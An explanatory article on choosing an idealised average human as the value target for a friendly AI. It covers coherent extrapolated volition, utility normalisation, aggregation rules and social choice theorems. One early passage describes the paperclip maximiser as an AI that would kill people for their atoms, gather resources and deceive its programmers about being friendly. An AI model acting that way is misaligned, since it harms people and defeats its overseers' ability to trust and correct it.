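# An idealised average human as the target for a friendly AI

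## The proposal and the argument for it

A friendly AI is an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people and whose goals lead it to benefit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), developed much of the early theory. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applies the term to any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world. It defines a friendly system as one that benefits people and does not harm them, whether or not anything inside it resembles human friendship.

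A friendly AI needs a target, the set of preferences its builders make it act on. One candidate is the preferences of an idealised average human. The builders would take what people prefer, correct it for ignorance and weakness, average out the differences between individuals, and give the AI the result. Proponents hope the average would contain no contradictions and be broadly good, because personal quirks would cancel out and ordinary people do harm mostly when their circumstances are bad.

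### Why someone has to choose a target

*David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a summary of the philosopher's analysis of superintelligent machines, uses Hume and Kant to consider whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would develop good values unaided. Chalmers mostly assumes Hume's view that values are independent of intelligence, which means a brilliant machine could have almost any goal. If Kant was right instead, a more rational machine will have better values, but people will have less control over what those values are.

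The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. According to an exchange on the economics site Econlib (2016), such a machine could kill people without hating them, because human bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. It would also have reason to improve itself, gather resources and persuade its programmers that it was friendly.

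Well-meant targets can fail just as badly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He thought a list of moral principles would be little better. If a person's values are written as a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, with one term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, then ten commandments capture at most ten terms, and those only roughly. An AI that followed the commandments would ignore the other terms and might, for instance, protect people from harm by restricting their liberty.

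Another problem is that the principles would be the programmers' own. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's ideas, imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Present-day programmers have no guarantee that their own convictions will look better to their descendants, so Yudkowsky looked for a target that did not depend on the programmers being right about morality.

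### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's answer starts from a puzzle about what it means to help someone. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Fred would be disappointed and wish he had chosen otherwise, because he wanted box A only for the diamond he thought was in it. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

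Idealisation means working out what someone would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had the character they wish they had. Yudkowsky calls the result extrapolated volition, whether for one person or a group.

In the example with the boxes, the step is so short that it is easy to miss. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks what code Fred would want a friendly AI to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and in that time he could become any of several different people, who would write different AIs. Even so, some of his present wishes clearly apply. Fred may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips.

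Yudkowsky used three rough measures for how far to trust an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act where the extrapolated volitions of humankind agree. He stated it as a series of clauses that he called poetic, each with its own function.

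The opening clauses describe how to idealise people. "Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, as with the boxes. "Thought faster" covers conclusions that people would reach with more time or brainpower. "Were more the people we wished we were" applies each person's own standards for themselves. For example, if Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow the hatred, the murder is not part of Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" requires the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, since a person who did all their moral thinking in isolation would reach odd conclusions.

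The middle clauses define where the AI may act. The extrapolation must converge, so where humanity's future depends on choices it has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. People's wishes must also "cohere rather than interfere". Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

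Yudkowsky also wanted a lower bar for preventing things than for bringing them about. Suppose that people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake and probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. (He was revising as he wrote. Later in the same paper he demoted these rules about agreement and influence from core parts of the design to optional ones.)

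Under the closing clauses, people's volitions determine which of their own desires should count. Because CEV was a way of asking humanity what it wants done, and humanity might want something other than CEV, those volitions may also rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

Arbital describes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) more plainly as doing what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, to whatever extent most of them would then want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips. The AI should leave people alone on matters where they might never agree, such as pizza toppings. Arbital also calls CEV far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI.

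In the argument for an average human, "coherent" means free of contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between people. A population's average can be perfectly consistent even if its members agree on very little.

### Where the average human comes in

The average human appears in the 2004 paper as a possible fallback for CEV, which does not itself average people. Near the end of the paper's discussion of failure, Yudkowsky considers the charge that most people are simply bad and asks what to do if humanity's extrapolated volition turned out badly. He says the programmers must not steer a running CEV towards results they like, but may switch it off. They could then extrapolate from "an idealized generic human", either as it stands or with an initial push towards altruism or "transpersonal philosophy". He also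 suggests an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people drawn from the nicest one per cent.

That is the whole passage. The generic human is a fallback, one of several things to try if the main proposal failed, and the programmers should get only a limited number of tries. Yudkowsky does not explain there how to build a generic human or why it would work better than using everyone together. The generic human is no longer part of the plan in the later Arbital account. The fallback in that account is to run the extrapolation again on everybody, leaving out whatever parts of people would act alone and without concern for others if they had the power.

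"Average human" can also mean several things, and the differences matter for everything that follows. Averaged preferences are one scale of better and worse made by combining the preferences of many people. An average human is a single constructed mind with typical human traits, which is what "generic human" suggests. CEV uses neither and looks for the points on which many extrapolated volitions agree. (The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an "aggregated volition" that sits closer to averaged preferences.)

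The three can lead to different choices. Suppose an AI could set the temperature of the whole planet, and half of humanity likes 15 °C best while the other half likes 25 °C. An average human would like 20 °C. Averaged preferences might also favour 20 °C if people's displeasure grows with the square of the distance from their favourite. But if people care only about coming within a degree of their favourite, the averaged preferences peak at 15 °C and 25 °C, and the average human's first choice of 20 °C gets the lowest possible score because it pleases nobody. Under CEV, the AI would find no agreement on a setting and would act only to rule out the temperatures that everyone rejects.

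### The fullest statement of the case

Something close to the generic human, which may have been an afterthought in 2004, was central to Yudkowsky's thinking in 2001. In his book of that year, the AI as a whole was to become what a "normative human" would have created, roughly a human whose moral reasoning was free of errors. To describe such a human without copying the programmers, he divided the mind into three layers. The bottom layer consists of complex traits that at least 99% of people share. The middle layer consists of traits that vary by degree along a bell curve, such as an ability or the strength of an emotion. The top layer consists of personal beliefs and ideas. The AI's morality was to rest on the lower two layers and take nothing from the programmer's top layer.

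Yudkowsky argues for averaging by picturing a person's preference as a cloud spread over possible events, densest where an event best satisfies the preference. Overlaying everyone's clouds for the same shared preference should produce a slightly larger cloud that still has a clear centre. But each person's selfishness favours a different person, so the combined cloud for selfishness is thin and centres about equally on everybody. Altruism points the same way in many people, so it builds up. He compares selfishness to ordinary light and altruism to a laser.

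Yudkowsky, who gives the fullest statement of the case, does not want to average everything. He thinks abilities that people regard as good should be at the top of the human range or beyond it. He also rejects averaging claims about fairness where that would reward an excessive demand. If one child demands a whole candy bar and another proposes equal halves, splitting the difference would give the first child three-quarters, which Yudkowsky considers unfair. At the bottom level he lets the majority's idea of fairness decide, and he supposes that the majority favours equal halves.

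The following year, Yudkowsky (2002) defended the shared layer in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. A reader had asked what evidence there was for moral traits common to all humans, and he cited the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that complex adaptations are almost always shared across a species. He did not claim to know which traits they were, since he expected the AI to work that out. He also imagined a conversation in which an AI asks what to do if greater intelligence made every human selfish. The programmer tentatively replies that it should respect all six billion living people equally and look beyond their "superimposed goals", so that beings yet to be born count as well. Yudkowsky evidently did not think that humanity's pooled goals settled what is good.

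Yudkowsky kept the picture of overlaid minds when he moved to CEV. In the 2004 paper, he says that the hatreds of enemies, such as Israelis and Palestinians or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, cancel because they point in opposite directions, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both love everyone. He also writes of satisfying a "statistical aggregate" of humankind. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the task as superposing the "reflective equilibria" of the whole species, meaning the views people would settle into once their principles and particular judgements no longer clashed.

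### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's case for the average relies on shared altruism. The full argument adds a claim that is not part of his case, that ordinary people do harm because of their circumstances. This claim comes from situationism, the view in social psychology that circumstances explain more of behaviour than character does, and it gives a further reason to think well of the ordinary person. Of the argument's other parts, cancellation and the clear centre come from the 2001 book, and idealisation comes from the 2004 paper.

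1. Combining the preferences of many people cancels individual quirks.
2. What is left is coherent.
3. What is left is mostly good, because ordinary people do harm mainly under bad circumstances.
4. Idealisation removes the errors that remain.
5. So an AI that acts on the result is safe.

"Good" and "safe" here go by the judgement of the people who would have to live with the AI.

Averaging people's scores cancels their quirks only if the quirks point in different directions. Suppose person i scores an outcome at c + eᵢ, where c is the score given by people's shared nature and eᵢ is that person's quirk. If the quirks of n people are independent, centre on zero and have a typical size of σ, their average has a typical size of σ/√n, which for eight billion people is about a ninety-thousandth of one person's quirk. But if a shared fault shifts everyone's score by b, it also shifts the average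 by b, however many people are included.

If everyone's preferences are numbers on one scale, averaging them produces a coherent ranking, because numbers cannot be ranked in a circle. Getting those numbers is difficult. Each person needs a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes they prefer more, and somebody has to decide how one person's units compare with another's. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that human psychology is not based on utility functions. Arbital gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and notes that experiments in behavioural economics find such circular preferences in real people.

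The premise about circumstances holds only if circumstances explain most ordinary harm and that harm has little effect on people's lasting preferences. Evidence that good people sometimes do terrible things under pressure is not enough to establish this. If nearly everyone would hurt a stranger in some common situation, then readiness to do so in that situation is a typical human disposition, and an average human would have it too. The AI's position is also a circumstance. Decent behaviour among equals, who can object and retaliate, does not show how someone would behave with overwhelming power.

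Idealisation can correct only certain kinds of fault. Learning where the diamond is corrects a factual error, and Fred's wish to hate nobody corrects his plan to kill Steve. But idealisation would not change a cruel preference that rests on no mistake and that its owner is content to have. CEV idealises people first and then looks for agreement, whereas the generic-human approach starts with a typical mind and idealises that. This difference in order can change the result, because a composite mind may wish to become something that few of the people it was built from wish to become.

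Even if all of this is true, "mostly good" falls short of safe. A fault that does little damage in an ordinary person could do a great deal in a machine that reshapes the world, so any faults that remain after averaging and idealisation must be harmless at that scale. The builders must also get the AI to act on the target they chose. Yudkowsky considered this the hard part and ranked choosing "something nice to do with the AI" as a problem of middling difficulty.

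## How an average human could be constructed

Builders who choose an average human as their target must still decide whose preferences to include, how to find out what those people prefer, how to put the answers on one scale and how to combine them. If they also want to idealise those preferences, they must choose whether to do it before or after combining them.

The builders can't leave decisions about how to construct the average human to the AI. Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that a procedure for pooling people's views can revise its own rules, but only after somebody has set the rules for the first round. For example, women in the United States got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Even in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the builders choose whose volitions may rewrite the procedure.

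### Whom to include

Constructing an average human requires deciding whom to include, even if the obvious choice is everyone. According to Baum, about a quarter of the people alive are under 15. Elections exclude children on the grounds that they lack the judgement to vote, but an AI built on adults alone would have the values of an older population. Baum also considers excluding serial killers and other violent people. Someone would then have to define who is unfit, and ideas of madness and mental illness have changed a great deal over the centuries.

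Future people are harder to include. They could vastly outnumber the living, and the living tend to care less about the distant future than about the present, so leaving future people out might let one generation use up resources at the expense of all the rest. But nobody can ask future people what they want, so living people would have to guess on their behalf. If every future person counted equally, the people guessing would control nearly all the votes.

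An average human excludes animals by definition, so pigs count only as far as people care about them. Baum thinks sufficiently advanced AIs might deserve inclusion, though a program that can copy itself could make enough copies to become the majority. People can also manipulate who is included, and Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* mentions fertility policy and genocide as possible methods.

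Researchers often don't say whose wishes an AI should follow. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) quote several definitions of a well-behaved AI that refer to what "we" want without explaining who "we" are. Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less, so a builder who includes more people should expect to have more conflicts to settle later.

### What to measure

The builders could watch what people choose, ask them what they value, or model their minds. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. Either her driving or her answers could be taken as her real view.

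Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones. The discount rates ranged from −6%, at which a later gain is worth more than the same gain now, to infinity, at which the future is worth nothing. Some of the variation came from what people were weighing, such as money or health, but much of it seemed to come from how the studies measured the rate. An AI managing the planet would behave very differently at the two ends of that range.

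A model of the mind could in principle predict both the fast driving and the green answers. It could also separate what people want from what they believe, which idealisation requires. A record of Fred's choices would show that he asked for box A, but not that he wanted the diamond. Nobody can yet build such a model of a whole person, so this is the most speculative of the methods.

### Putting people on one scale

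Suppose the builders have somehow measured everyone. Economists can derive a utility function from a person's choices between gambles. If Ana is indifferent between getting W for certain and a coin toss between X and Y, then W's utility for her is halfway between those of X and Y. But her choices don't fix the size of her units, because her utilities would describe the same choices if they were all multiplied by ten.

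That freedom can decide the outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben each value X at 1 and Y at 0, while Cem values X at 0 and Y at 10.

| | Ana | Ben | Cem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, raw | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Y, raw | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| X, rescaled to 0–1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Y, rescaled to 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

Y has the higher raw average, and X has the higher rescaled average. Which result is right depends on why Cem gave a 10. If Y is a medicine he needs and X is a flower bed that Ana and Ben would quite like, rescaling discards the most important fact in the case, the strength of his need. If he simply writes bigger numbers than other people, the raw average gives him too much influence.

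The table uses the range rule, which replaces each score u with (u − min)/(max − min). This treats the gap between best and worst as equally large for everybody. The variance rule replaces u with (u − mean)/(standard deviation), which treats the typical spread of a person's scores as equally large for everybody. With only two options, the rules always give the same ranking, because each person's scores have only one gap to rescale.

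With more options, the range rule and the variance rule can disagree. Suppose there are ten. Cem scores five of them, including Y, at 1 and the other five, including X, at 0. Ana and Ben each score one option at 1, one at 0, X at 0.65, Y at 0.35 and the remaining six at 0.5. If the choice comes down to X or Y, the range rule favours Y, because Cem's gap of 1 outweighs Ana's and Ben's combined gap of 0.6. But Cem's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, while Ana's and Ben's each have one of about 0.23. Measured in standard deviations, Cem's gap is 2 and theirs add up to about 2.6, so the variance rule favours X. The range rule gives more weight than the variance rule to people who, like Cem, score every option at one extreme or the other.

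MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give an example that they think counts against the range rule. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure between moral theories, but they consider their arguments relevant to comparing people as well. Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony. The range rule makes one lie as bad as that worst case, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. An AI that applied the rule to a population in which one person in a hundred held the absolute view would reach the same conclusion.

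MacAskill and his co-authors judge a scaling rule by whether it gives everyone an equal say. Suppose there are two options, and plot each person's score for one against their score for the other. People who don't care either way lie on the diagonal and have no influence on the result. The further someone is from the diagonal, the more influence they have. Putting everyone at the same straight-line distance from it is equivalent to using the variance rule, and the argument extends to any finite number of options. (Measuring distance by the largest difference alone leads back to the range rule.) They also ask how much a small increase in someone's weight would improve the decision by that person's own standards. Only the variance rule makes this improvement equal for everyone. They tentatively prefer the variance rule because both arguments support it.

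They distinguish claiming that people's preferences are equally strong from treating them as equal out of fairness, for instance to stop a "utility monster" with colossal desires from dictating to everyone else. The fairness reading seems much easier to defend, but it makes the averaged target partly a political settlement, and someone in desperate need may get no more weight than someone with a mild wish.

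Both rules also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the original example with Ana, Ben and Cem also included Z, a catastrophe that Ana and Ben score at −9 and Cem scores at 0. Under the range rule, Ana's scores become 1 for X, 0.9 for Y and 0 for Z. Y now beats X by 0.93 to 0.67, although nobody was going to choose Z. The variance rule also switches to Y. An AI that could do almost anything would have many such catastrophes on its list.

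The builders could rescale for each decision, using only the available options. MacAskill and his co-authors show that this can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. They prefer to fix the scale once, over every option the AI might ever face, weighted by how likely the AI is to face it. That requires a probability for every possible set of options, and they admit that a decision-maker will often have little idea where a given option falls on that scale.

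Economists have tried to avoid such statistics by finding a common unit for everyone's utility. Dollars would work if an extra dollar always added the same amount to anyone's utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, extend the idea to any change that works like an extra quantity of a good, and they call two people's utilities comparable when one such unit fits both. They show that, for people who choose consistently between gambles, several famous methods differ only in the unit chosen. These include the sum of utilities that the economist John Harsanyi defended, the range rule followed by addition, and the Nash function, which multiplies people's gains. Their theory does not measure what anyone feels, and where several units fit, the planner needs a further economic or ethical reason to pick one. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes another proposal,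 by Fleurbaey and Zuber, which sets the scale so that a little extra consumption counts equally for anyone at the poverty line.

Builders can't average values that people refuse to trade off, whatever unit they choose. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict driving. If each preference has infinite strength, the two have no average. Capping the strength would give them one, but it would misrepresent both people.

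### Combining the results

Averaging is one way to combine the rescaled scores. Korinek and Balwit also describe a rule that looks only at the worst-off person, and the Nash function multiplies the scores instead of adding them. Give Ana, Ben and Cem a compromise, W, that each of them scores at 0.6 on the rescaled range:

| Rule | X | Y | W | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 | X |
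| Worst-off person | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | W |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | W |

Unlike the other two rules, averaging lets two people's full satisfaction make up for Cem getting nothing. Korinek and Balwit's own, more modest suggestion is that an AI follow only the rankings on which society generally agrees. This is close to CEV and leaves many questions unanswered.

The builders might prefer to average minds, as the term "generic human" suggests. They would then need a unit for each trait instead of a common unit of utility, which raises the same problem. Suppose Ana will give up one unit of comfort if strangers gain at least ten, and Cem will do it if strangers gain at least one. The average gain they require is 5.5. But Ana could equally be described as giving strangers' gains a weight of 0.1, and Cem as giving them a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.55, which corresponds to a required gain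 of about 1.8. The same two people therefore yield two different average humans, one about three times as generous as the other.

### Goertzel's aggregated and blended volition

Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, proposed a way of combining people that works on beliefs and goals together. He calls a set of goals and beliefs a "gobs", and he keeps the two together because goals usually make sense only in the light of beliefs. A person can hold several gobses to different degrees, and these may contain contradictions. Given a measure of how far apart any two gobses are, the AI looks for one that does well on four criteria:

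- logical consistency
- compactness, meaning how simply a computer could represent it
- average similarity to the gobses in the population
- the amount of evidence for its beliefs

Goertzel acknowledged that the builders must still choose how to take the average, which model of computation to use for compactness, which logic to use for consistency, how to measure evidence, how to weigh the criteria against one another, and which search algorithm to use.

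The choice of average alone can change the result considerably. The suggested method is a power average, with the power p left open. If three people are placed on a line, two at 0 and one at 10, their average is the point that minimises the mean of their distances from it, each raised to the power p. With p = 1 this point is 0, the majority's position. With p = 2 it is 3.33, and as p grows it approaches 5, halfway between the extremes. The weights given to the criteria matter just as much. If nearly everyone believes that a harmless plant is poisonous, similarity favours keeping the belief and evidence favours dropping it, so the AI's policy on the plant depends on the weights.

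Goertzel considered this freedom to choose settings a feature, and suspected that CEV would have just as many settings if anyone wrote it out precisely. He may well be right about CEV. But people who disagree about the goals will also disagree about the settings, and whoever chooses the settings brings back some of the personal influence that Yudkowsky wanted to keep out.

The proposal leaves out extrapolation. Goertzel changes Yudkowsky's story about Fred's plan to murder Steve so that Fred instead plans to marry Susie. Fred disapproves of marrying for sex appeal and hopes to outgrow lust, so by the same reasoning an AI could conclude that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel thinks most people would be very wary of a machine that told them such things. He also doubts that there is one future Fred to consult. Fred might develop in many directions, an average of the possible Freds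 would depend on the kind of average, and the present Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Finally, Goertzel regards working through one's own illusions as part of being human, and an AI would take that away by going straight to the result.

Goertzel had also seen a small version of the problem in software. When he gave a probabilistic reasoning system inconsistent beliefs and had it repair them one at a time, it sometimes ended up with a set very different from the original, even though there was a consistent set close to the original. This shows that a series of sensible corrections can overshoot, though he acknowledged that it wasn't a test of extrapolation. Leaving extrapolation out keeps more of humanity's bad side in, possibly including wishes like Fred's to kill Steve, and Goertzel accepted this. As a mild safeguard, he suggested sampling people's goals only when they are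 in a reflective mood, which would leave out the goals they have in a rage.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) renames the proposal Coherent Blended Volition, because readers had wrongly taken "aggregated" to mean averaged. A blend takes the essential elements of different views and makes something new from them. If one person wants meat and another wants no animal to die, an average might be half as much meat, while a blend might be meat grown without animals. Everyone involved has to agree that enough of their own view has survived, so there may be no acceptable blend, even though any set of numbers has an average. Goertzel and Pitt want people to do the blending themselves, in long, moderated exchanges between those who would not normally talk to each other, because they think tools to support this are easier to build than software that extrapolates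 minds.

### Idealising before or after averaging

Builders who do want to idealise preferences must decide whether to do it before or after averaging them. If f(x) is what a preference x becomes after idealisation, idealising first gives the average of f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on, while averaging first gives f of the average. The two are sure to match only if f is a straight-line function, and changes of mind rarely work like that. For example, people who think hard about how much strangers matter, on a scale from 0 to 1, might end up at whichever extreme is nearer. If Ana and Ben start at 0.4 and Cem at 0.9, idealising first moves them to 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.33. Averaging first gives 0.57, which idealisation then moves to 1.

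Mistakes of fact can have the same effect. Suppose Ana and Ben score drug X at 1 and drug Y at 0 because they think X is the cure. Cem has read the trials, knows that Y is the cure, and gives the opposite scores. If the builders correct each person's beliefs first, all three choose Y. If they average the scores first, X wins by 0.67 to 0.33, and they can no longer correct the mistake because the scores don't include the beliefs behind them. Averaging doesn't cancel out the mistake either, because Ana and Ben share it.

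Anyone who averages first has to average the beliefs too, and the method matters. Say Ana is 90% sure that a bridge is safe and Ben is 50% sure. An inspector then finds a crack of a kind nine times as likely in an unsafe bridge. If they learn this separately, Ana drops to 50% and Ben to 10%, for an average of 30%. If the builders average first, they get 70%, and the crack lowers that to 21%. The order doesn't matter if they instead multiply the odds and take the square root. Odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and the answer after the crack is found is 25% either way. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves a general result. Under mild conditions, a group can have consistent preferences and also learn rationally only if it averages its members' values in the ordinary way and combines their beliefs geometrically, as in the square-root method.

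This covers learning facts, but idealisation also includes reflecting on one's own character, and there a composite mind may reach conclusions that no member would reach. Suppose Ana always tells the truth and doesn't mind hurting people's feelings, while Ben hates hurting people and sees nothing wrong with a white lie. Both are content, so idealising them separately changes nothing. An average of the two is fairly committed to honesty and fairly distressed by hurt feelings, a conflict that neither of them has. On reflection, it might try to resolve this conflict by deciding that people should talk to each other less.

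The composite would also have to reflect alone, without the company that Yudkowsky expected to make people nicer. Baum is less sure that company helps, since groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. If the builders idealise each person before averaging, the reflection can happen either alone or in company, but they then have to run eight billion extrapolations, each with its own spread and muddle.

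## Whether the average would be coherent

Economists have proved that adding up people's utilities produces a ranking without contradictions if each person's preferences contain no contradictions and everyone agrees about the facts. This result is the strongest argument that the average would be coherent. But real people may not meet either condition, and the proof covers only averaged preferences, not a constructed average human.

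### The case for a weighted sum

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built a theory of consistent choice between gambles. It rests on four conditions, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state roughly as follows:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
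- Independence: if A is better than B, adding the same chance of C to both does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

People who meet all four conditions choose as if they gave every outcome a number and ranked gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's number times its probability. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. An AI needs the other conditions too, because it will rarely be certain what its actions will lead to.

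Averaging preserves all four. Suppose person i has the utility function uᵢ and the weight wᵢ, and the group's score for an outcome x is

W(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x)

If a gamble gives outcome x with probability p(x), the weighted sum of people's expected utilities is

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₓ p(x)uᵢ(x) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(x) = Σₓ p(x)W(x)

The two sides differ only in the order of addition. The right-hand side is the expected value of W, so the group ranks gambles exactly as a single consistent person with the utility function W would.

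The economist John Harsanyi proved a kind of converse in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose the individuals and the group all meet the four conditions, and the group ranks A above B whenever A is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Then the group's ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

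Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the reason with fruit. Suppose Ana likes apples, Ben likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. One coin toss gives them both the fruit they like on heads and gives them both coconuts on tails. Another gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut on heads, and Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry on tails. In both tosses, each of them has an even chance of the fruit they like and an even chance of a coconut. Neither cares which toss takes place, so a group that respects unanimity can't care either. If two coconuts score 0, it follows that

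½W(apple, strawberry) = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

Pleasing both people is therefore worth exactly as much as pleasing Ana plus pleasing Ben.

People who value equality may object that the second toss always leaves one person with a coconut while the other enjoys their fruit. But if the builders replace the average with a rule that looks at the worst-off person, they have to give up unanimity or coherence. Suppose a coin toss gives Ana 1 and Ben 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails, while a safe option gives each of them 0.4. Both prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the builders look at the worst-off person after the toss, it scores 0, so the safe option wins although both people prefer the toss. If they look at the worst-off person's prospects before the toss, it scores 0.5 although both of its possible results score 0, and nobody who maximises expected utility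 ranks a gamble above everything it can lead to. Multiplying people's scores instead of averaging them creates the same problem.

### Weights and muddled individuals

Any positive weights will give a coherent result. Giving one person a weight of 0.999 and sharing the rest among everyone else produces a result as coherent as weighting everyone equally. Even equal weights mean little without a rule for putting different people's preferences on a common scale.

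Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. An observer who meets the four conditions ranks outcomes by (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, which is an average. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, raise several difficulties. It is unclear who is making the judgement once the observer has set aside all their own preferences. Alice can imagine some of what it is like to be Cleopatra, but presumably not all of it. If observers may choose their own probabilities of being each person, each choice produces different weights. An AI with detailed models of people might do better than Alice at imagining Cleopatra, but it would still need a reason to make the chances equal.

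Harsanyi also assumed that the individuals were coherent. Korinek and Balwit note that people pursue several goals at once and that the tensions between these goals change over time, which can produce behaviour that fits no utility function. Averaging can't repair this, because if everyone on earth shared the circular preferences of Arbital's diner, there would be no utilities to average. The builders could choose the numbers that best fit people's choices, but then they would be deciding which of those choices to overrule. Idealisation might help, because someone who noticed that their preferences were circular would probably want to fix them. But reversing any one of the three preferences would do that, and a diner who knew more about toppings might still not know which one to reverse.

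### Rankings without strengths

Strength of preference is hard to measure, so the builders might ask people only to rank the options. Then even perfectly coherent people can form an incoherent group, as the French mathematician Condorcet found in the 18th century. Suppose three people rank three options:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Cem | Z | X | Y |

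Ana and Cem prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Cem prefer Z to X. An AI that followed the majority would replace X with Z, Z with Y and Y with X. It would end up where it started, even though two of the three people favoured each change.

Adding up how strongly people prefer each option breaks the circle. Suppose Ana scores X, Y and Z at 1, 0.9 and 0, Ben scores them at 0, 1 and 0.2, and Cem scores them at 0.5, 0 and 1. The totals are 1.5, 1.9 and 1.2, so Y wins. Ana and Cem prefer X to Y, but Ben's preference for Y is stronger than theirs combined.

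Majority preferences don't always form cycles. If the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite, as they might when choosing a global temperature, the median person's favourite can't lose a majority vote. This guarantee no longer holds when the options differ in many ways at once, as they would for an AI that reshapes the world.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other voting rule solves the problem completely. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

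- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X and Y.
- There is no dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.

The builders could average people's rankings by giving an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Suppose three people rank the options X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y beats X by 7 points to 6. If the two people then move Z to last place, X beats Y by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether X is better than Y.

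Averaged utilities avoid Arrow's theorem because they contain more information than rankings, but only if that information includes comparisons between people. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains if the builders know how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare the strength of preferences between people. The average is therefore coherent only because the builders have imposed a common scale.

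### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's gambles have known probabilities, like roulette. Important decisions are usually more like betting on horses, where people judge the chances differently. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler observe in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree widely about how to achieve them.

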